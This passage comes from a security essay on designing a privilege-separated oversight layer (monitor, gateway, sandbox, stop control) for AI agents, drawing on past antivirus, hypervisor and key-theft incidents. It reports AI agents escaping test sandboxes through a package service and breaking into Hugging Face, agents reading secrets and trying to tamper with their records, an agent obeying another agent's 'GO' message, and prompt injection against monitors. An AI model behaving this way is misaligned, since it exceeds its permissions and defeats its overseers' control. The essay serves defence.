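The objection treats seeing, interpreting and acting as a single privilege. Collecting a file requires high privilege, but interpreting it does not. Defender's sandbox and the Windows endpoint security platform both separate the two jobs. This is safer, but an attacker who takes over a sandboxed scanner can probably still read any files that pass through it, which would be serious harm for some companies.

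Splitting a product can also make it easier to monitor. In the original version of Xen, the services shared one machine, and it was hard to tell which guest depended on which service. In the split version, Colp and colleagues could record every such connection in a protected log. If someone later discovered a flaw, a provider could list every guest that had relied on the faulty component.

The vendors' objection is strongest for confidential computing, which reduces visibility on purpose. If the host can't read a guest's memory, neither can a security tool on the host, so the guest's owner has to rely on tools inside the guest, where an intruder may already have control.

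### The matrix

The table shows how each design would have affected the twelve main cases. "Stops" means the design would have prevented the main harm, and "limits" means it would have reduced the damage or forced the attacker to do more. The entries are judgements, since nobody can rerun the attacks.

| Case | Privilege separation | Memory-safe code | Smaller or verified hypervisor | Confidential computing | Narrower authority |
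|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISS products, 2004 (Witty) | Limits | Stops | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Symantec engine, 2016 | Limits | Stops | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Defender engine, 2017 | Limits | Stops | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| SAML signing keys, 2020 | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Limits |
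| Microsoft consumer key, 2023 | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Stops |
| Okta support system, 2023 | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Limits |
| CrowdStrike Falcon, 2024 | Limits | Limits | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| ESXi, 2025 | Limits (already in use) | Probably stops | Probably stops | Limits | Little effect |
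| Entra ID, 2025 | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Limits |
| Defender clean-up and updates, 2026 | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Stops some |
| Apex One server, 2026 | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Limits |
| vCenter, 2026 | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Limits | Limits |

Reducing or improving code does almost nothing about stolen keys. Suppose Microsoft had rebuilt its consumer login service in 2022 as 1,000 lines of verified code but kept the 2016 key. Storm-0558 could still have signed tokens without touching the new service, and the mail system would have accepted them. Regular key rotation would have made the stolen key useless.

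Narrowing authority is just as weak against a flaw in the code that must stay privileged. A company could require two people to approve every vCenter command and grant administrator rights for only an hour at a time. An attacker who controlled one guest and had a working exploit for ESXi's virtual network adapter would still reach the host without going through vCenter.

A vendor of scan engines should therefore start with sandboxes and safer languages, while an identity provider gains more from shorter-lived and narrower keys. Hypervisor vendors need both approaches, because an attacker can reach the host through a virtual device or the management server. Neither of the two management servers has a "stops" in its row, because a design can divide the authority they need or slow its use but can't remove all of it.

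## What the record implies for a privileged AI oversight layer

Software that can stop every AI agent in a company is a kind of management server, so its designers can't remove all of its authority either. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a browser or a mailbox, that let it act with little human direction. A company that runs many of them may want an oversight layer with four parts:

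- A monitor reads the agents' transcripts, which record what each agent was told, what it wrote and what it did.
- A gateway carries traffic between the agents and the models or services they use. It often stores the API keys, the passwords that programs use with those services.
- A sandbox limits what an agent's code can reach.
- A stop control pauses or terminates agents.

### Falcon Guardian

CrowdStrike sells most of this as one product. On 1 September, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced Falcon Guardian. It says the product finds the AI agents on a customer's Windows and macOS computers, blocks those the customer hasn't approved, and links each prompt to the actions that followed. In November, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that its AI Gateway, which inspects prompts and responses at a central point, was generally available. It also announced "hooks" that apply a customer's rules inside popular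 agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

The AI Kill Switch came out at the same time. According to CrowdStrike, an authorized administrator can use it to terminate an agent, keep the agent from restarting on a chosen group of machines, and cut off its access to the company network. Guardian records each action in an audit trail.

All of this comes from the vendor's own announcements, which include no independent tests and slightly overstate what the product can do now. CrowdStrike calls the Kill Switch "available today", but for now it terminates agents only at the gateway, with termination on the computer itself coming "soon". CrowdStrike argues elsewhere that tools that monitor only the network can't detect an agent whose model runs on the same computer. By that reasoning, the Kill Switch can't yet terminate such an agent.

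The hooks, the network inspection and the monitoring of the computer all use "a single Falcon sensor", CrowdStrike's endpoint agent, which crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024. The gateway is a central service, so at least part of it presumably runs elsewhere. Existing customers have nothing new to install, but one faulty update to the shared sensor could disable several kinds of oversight at once.

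### Four components and their precedents

| Component | Precedent | What they have in common | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Antivirus scanner | Reads material that an attacker may have written | Symantec, 2016 |
| Gateway | Identity provider | Holds secrets that other systems accept | Microsoft's consumer key, 2023 |
| Sandbox | Hypervisor | Has to offer services to the code it confines | ESXi, 2025 |
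| Stop control | Management server | Can command every machine or agent | Apex One and vCenter, 2026 |

An AI monitor, like an antivirus scanner, reads input that attackers can control. An agent's transcript includes the web pages, emails and files it has read, so anyone who can send the agent an email can write part of what the monitor reads. Symantec's customers had the same problem in 2016, when an attacker could attack the scanner by sending an email, even if the recipient never opened it.

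The comparison between a gateway and an identity provider is looser. A stolen API key, like a stolen signing key, works until its owner replaces it, but it gives access to only one account. A gateway also reads all the traffic that passes through it, so it has some of a scanner's weaknesses.

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents escaped their sandboxes during tests of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through an internal package service that could reach the internet, and they exploited flaws in that service.

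Like one of VMware's virtual devices, the package service sat outside the sandbox but had to process requests from inside. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that blocking direct access is not enough when confined code can reach shared services that lead outside. It now requires virtual machines for high-risk code, with independent layers of network isolation at the sandbox and around the whole computer cluster. It is also adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundaries. Carrera gave much the same advice about vCenter, whose firewall an intruder with the right credentials can turn off.

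A sandbox can also fail because of somebody else's mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment gave them internet access. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which testers deliberately gave the model internet access and it took unauthorized actions there. A correctly configured sandbox would have helped in the first three incidents, but the fourth called for narrower permissions or a monitor that could step in. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic planned changes to containment and monitoring, along with new rules for outside testers.

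How closely a stop control resembles a management server depends on the commands it accepts. The Apex One server could install code on every agent it managed, which made it valuable to an attacker. A control that can only pause AI agents is much less useful to an attacker. Most of the commands CrowdStrike describes for the Kill Switch are similarly limited, but the sensor that carries them out has far wider powers.

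### LiteLLM: a gateway attacked through a security scanner

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs call language models from many companies in one format. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* notes that companies also use it to manage their API keys centrally. Between March and June 2026, attackers targeted it in three ways.

On 24 March, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the Python Package Index, where programmers download Python software. The malicious code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets from the computers that installed it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their automated release process, and attackers who had compromised Trivy used it to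 obtain a token for publishing on PyPI.

PyPI presents the link to Trivy as fact. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), published while the company's investigation was still under way, says only that the developers "believe" the attack began there. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) also supports the link, placing the attack in a wider campaign that started with Trivy on 19 March and reached KICS, another security scanner.

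The scanner only had to read LiteLLM's code, but it ran where it could expose a publishing token. With that token, the attackers could reach the secrets of LiteLLM's users, who may never have heard of Trivy. LiteLLM has since rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and adopted a PyPI feature that replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones, which gives a thief very little time to use them.

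PyPI says the malicious versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, but LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, as do its founders Dholakia and Jaff in *Security Townhall Updates*. PyPI's figure fits the downloads better. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, which would be nearly 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes. All versions of LiteLLM together normally get about 1,700 a minute.

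The number of victims was probably well below 119,000, because automated systems often download a package again each time they build a program. LiteLLM also says that its cloud service and official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, were not affected. The image specifies exact component versions, so it did not pick up the new release. The attackers compromised the published package, and none of these accounts describes them taking over a company's running gateway.

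PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", which means waiting until a version is, for example, three days old before installing it. This would have protected every user in March, because PyPI blocked the malicious versions within three hours. But a cooldown delays security fixes unless the company makes an exception for them, and LiteLLM's users soon needed such a fix.

Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, reported that attackers began exploiting CVE-2026-42208 in late April, days after it became public. The flaw, which had a severity score of 9.3, was in the code that the LiteLLM gateway uses to check API keys, and it let an attacker read and possibly change the gateway's database. CISA added it to the KEV catalogue in May. In June it added another exploited LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, which let attackers run commands.

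The April and June flaws were in the gateway itself, so they are better evidence than the March attack that gateways attract intruders. Three incidents in one product can't establish that gateways are less secure than other software, but they show that attackers have already moved on from antivirus engines and hypervisors to software that manages AI.

### An oversight layer for 1,000 agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, and each needs credentials for five systems, such as mail and a code repository. The company could buy a single service that reads every transcript, stores all 5,000 credentials, starts and stops the agents, and keeps the log. An intruder who took over this service could act as any agent, give new instructions to all of them, and delete the evidence.

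The company could instead divide the work, much as OpenSSH divides a login between two processes:

1. **The reader** receives copies of the transcripts. It has no credentials and no internet access. For each problem it finds, it can send only the agent's number, one of ten categories and a severity from 1 to 5.
2. **The enforcer** is a small program that receives these reports. It can pause an agent or revoke its credentials, and nothing else.
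3. **The log** is append-only, which means that the other parts can add entries but can't change or delete them. A second copy is kept on a machine with different administrators.
4. **Ten gateways** each serve 100 agents and hold their credentials, which expire after an hour.
5. **Two keys**, which different people hold, are both needed to restart paused agents, to change the enforcer's rules or to authorize the service that issues new credentials.

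| Part the intruder takes over | What the intruder gains | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Single service | All transcripts and 5,000 credentials, command of 1,000 agents, control of the log | Nothing in the oversight layer |
| Reader | All new transcripts, and the power to hide real alerts or send false ones | Credentials, agents' instructions, the log's earlier entries |
| Enforcer | The power to pause every agent, revoke every credential or ignore alerts | Transcripts, new credentials, agents' instructions |
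| Log server | Stored records, and the power to add false ones or damage one copy | The second copy, the agents |
| One gateway | The traffic of 100 agents and their 500 current credentials | The other 900 agents |
| One key | Nothing without the other key | All actions that need both keys |

An attacker who compromised the reader could still do serious damage, because transcripts can contain confidential documents and sometimes passwords that an agent has come across. The company can remove known credentials from the copies before the reader receives them, but it can't remove every secret without also removing material the reader needs to make its judgments.

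A compromised reader could also suppress alerts. The company can check for this by adding test transcripts with known problems. If the reader dropped half of all alerts at random, its chance of reporting all ten of ten tests would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. An intruder who could recognize the tests would report those and suppress the rest, so the tests have to look like ordinary work. OpenAI is adding automated checks of roughly this kind to find out whether its controls still work as intended.

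An intruder in the enforcer could cause an expensive outage but couldn't use the enforcer to copy the company's mail or install software. The company could recover by cleaning the enforcer and restarting the agents with the two keys. An intruder in a gateway is more dangerous because they could keep collecting fresh credentials for as long as they stayed there. The credentials' hourly expiry helps mainly after the company has removed the intruder.

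As with separate management servers, the division achieves little if all the parts accept the same administrator's password or run on the same endpoint sensor. OpenAI's incident is an example of this risk. On 19 July, its AI agents read 956 secrets from a service that stored credentials for many systems. Those secrets included sensor credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, which helped protect that same service. OpenAI's list of events doesn't record any use of these credentials.

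### Where the analogy fails

An antivirus engine can treat a file as data and never as instructions. A buffer overflow breaks this separation, and defences such as DEP help to restore it. A language model does not firmly separate data from instructions. A monitor built on one receives a single stream of text containing both its instructions and the transcript it has to judge, and its training determines how it responds to each sentence. If an email in the transcript contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the monitor may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

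LiteLLM's April flaw, an SQL injection, was a similar confusion in ordinary software. In an SQL injection, a program puts an outsider's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the text separately, as a parameter, which the database never treats as a command. Nobody has an equally reliable remedy for language models.

The agents in OpenAI's incident had trouble deciding whose instructions to obey. According to OpenAI, one agent had paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" on a message board the agents had set up, and the first took this as authorization and continued. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part. This evidence is indirect because the agents weren't acting as monitors, but a monitor also has to read other agents' messages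 without obeying them. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, which should make the mistake rarer but can't guarantee that it never happens.

The reader in the example can send only a number, a category and a severity because of the risk of prompt injection. A sandbox doesn't stop an attacker from influencing a monitor's verdict, because the attacker only needs the monitor to read some text. But if the monitor can't pass on free text, the attacker can't use it to send instructions to the enforcer or to another model. CrowdStrike says Guardian detects prompt injection with its own SafeMind models. If these are also language models, it would be sensible to limit their output in the same way.

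A monitor's mistakes are also harder to correct than a scanner's. Symantec fixed the overflow in its ASPack unpacker by comparing two numbers, and the fix worked for every file. If a monitor misses a dangerous transcript, its developers can retrain it or rewrite its instructions. The monitor will then probably catch similar transcripts, but nobody can show that it will catch all of them, and it may get worse at recognizing something else.

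OpenAI's evidence for its monitors has this weakness. The monitors read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. OpenAI had not run them on the tests that led to the incident. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had also used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at recognizing this kind of behaviour. The result is therefore weaker evidence that they would catch a different kind of incident.

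An AI monitor is safer than an antivirus engine in one respect. Exploiting a scanner's parser gives an attacker the parser's privileges, while fooling a monitor produces only a wrong verdict. This advantage disappears if the monitor holds credentials or can run commands.

The other major difference is that the monitored system may look for flaws itself. A malicious file does what its author planned, but an AI agent can examine its surroundings and try something else when its first attempt fails. OpenAI brought a rebuilt package service online on 6 July, after blocking one route the agents had used to gain administrator rights. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet through it. Armory Castle had months to use its vCenter flaw because nobody had noticed it, whereas these agents needed only about two days to find another way in after the defenders had closed one.

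OpenAI advises other organizations to assume that models may attack "the control environment itself". It found that its models sometimes tried to tamper with their own records, although none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. An oversight layer should therefore keep its log where the agents have no permission to write.

These agents were more dangerous than a typical office assistant. OpenAI was testing their ability to hack, had reduced their safeguards, and had set some tasks that may have been impossible. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. A company that uses ordinary agents faces less risk from them, but it still has to consider outsiders who use AI to find flaws.

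### Whether oversight needs broad access

CrowdStrike makes a reasonable case for giving one product access to everything. It says that hooks inside an agent capture the prompt but miss the model's response and some of the agent's actions, and that a network monitor can inspect traffic but can't stop what happens on the computer. In its view, only software on the computer can observe everything an agent executes. CrowdStrike has an interest in this conclusion because it already has a sensor there, but its description of the gaps is plausible.

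OpenAI's incident also supports broad monitoring, but for a different reason. The company had good monitors but wasn't using them on these tests. One of its teams had noticed unauthorized internet access and message-board activity in late May, but the people who handled an outage in early July didn't understand what those signs meant. More privilege separation would not have corrected either failure. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools, and it is adding sensors to the machines they run on.

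The component that reads the AI agent's activity should probably see nearly everything, but, like an antivirus scanner, it doesn't need the authority to act on what it sees. CrowdStrike's sensor could send its records of prompts, traffic and actions to a separate service that connects them but can't command any machine. Something on the computer would still have to collect the records and stop the agent.

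A split design is slower because the reader has to send a report to the enforcer, and its fixed set of categories leaves out details that might help the enforcer respond sensibly. The company also has more parts to patch and more passwords to manage. A firm with 20 agents and no security staff might misconfigure such a system and would probably be safer with one well-run product. For 1,000 agents with access to important systems, the damage from losing a single service that holds all the privileges seems large enough to justify the extra work.

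OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own systems and recommends several overlapping, independent controls, so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Controls are difficult to make independent when they all rely on one vendor's sensor, however many features it offers.

### Halting or continuing

An agent may keep working while people investigate an alert. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity if they can't establish that the alert is false within another 30 minutes. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the agent can keep working for an hour. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after they first got information out of one of its servers.

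Pausing first and investigating afterwards would be faster. If each of the 1,000 agents takes 200 actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one action in 1,000, there are 200 false alarms a day. If each one pauses an agent for 30 minutes, the company loses 100 of its 24,000 daily agent-hours, or about 0.4%.

The larger burden is staff time, because checking those alarms takes 100 hours a day. Five people working eight hours each could clear only 80 alarms. More than 100 agents would still be paused after the first day, and the backlog would keep growing. Paused agents raise no alarms, so the backlog would eventually level off, but only once about 600 of the 1,000 agents were paused. Long before then, the company would probably have made the monitor less sensitive. Automatic pausing is therefore practical only if false alarms are rare, or if the company reserves it for the most severe alarms.

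OpenAI's stated end goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. CrowdStrike seems to want both automatic shutdown and human control. It promotes the Kill Switch as "human in control", but CrowdStrike (2026) also describes AI agents that investigate other agents and reach a verdict in seconds, leading to immediate termination. Customers can choose how much each agent may do without approval. Automatic shutdown gives attackers a new way to disable a company's agents, because they could write text that makes the monitor raise false alarms. A pause is a better automatic response than termination, since staff can reverse it without losing the agent's work.

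Deciding what to do is harder when a monitor stops working than when it raises an alarm. The company faces the same choice as when an endpoint agent stops responding. Letting the AI agents continue during an hour's failure in the example leaves about 8,300 actions unmonitored, while halting them stops the work of all 1,000 agents. Halting is clearly right for OpenAI's tests, which can wait, but a hospital that relies on agents to pass on laboratory results may not be able to.

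The company can decide in advance what each kind of agent may do if the monitor stops. Agents that can send money, change code or alter permissions should lose those rights immediately. Agents that only sort documents could continue for a while if the log still records what they do, but they should lose internet access because they can leak what they read.

The enforcer should apply this rule, because a failed monitor can't be relied on to report its own failure. The monitor could send the enforcer a signal every ten seconds, and the enforcer could start removing rights after a minute without one. If the enforcer fails too, the agents' credentials still expire within an hour, which stops the agents without a command. But a long failure of the service that issues credentials would also stop all 1,000 agents, so the company needs people who can do the most urgent work by hand.
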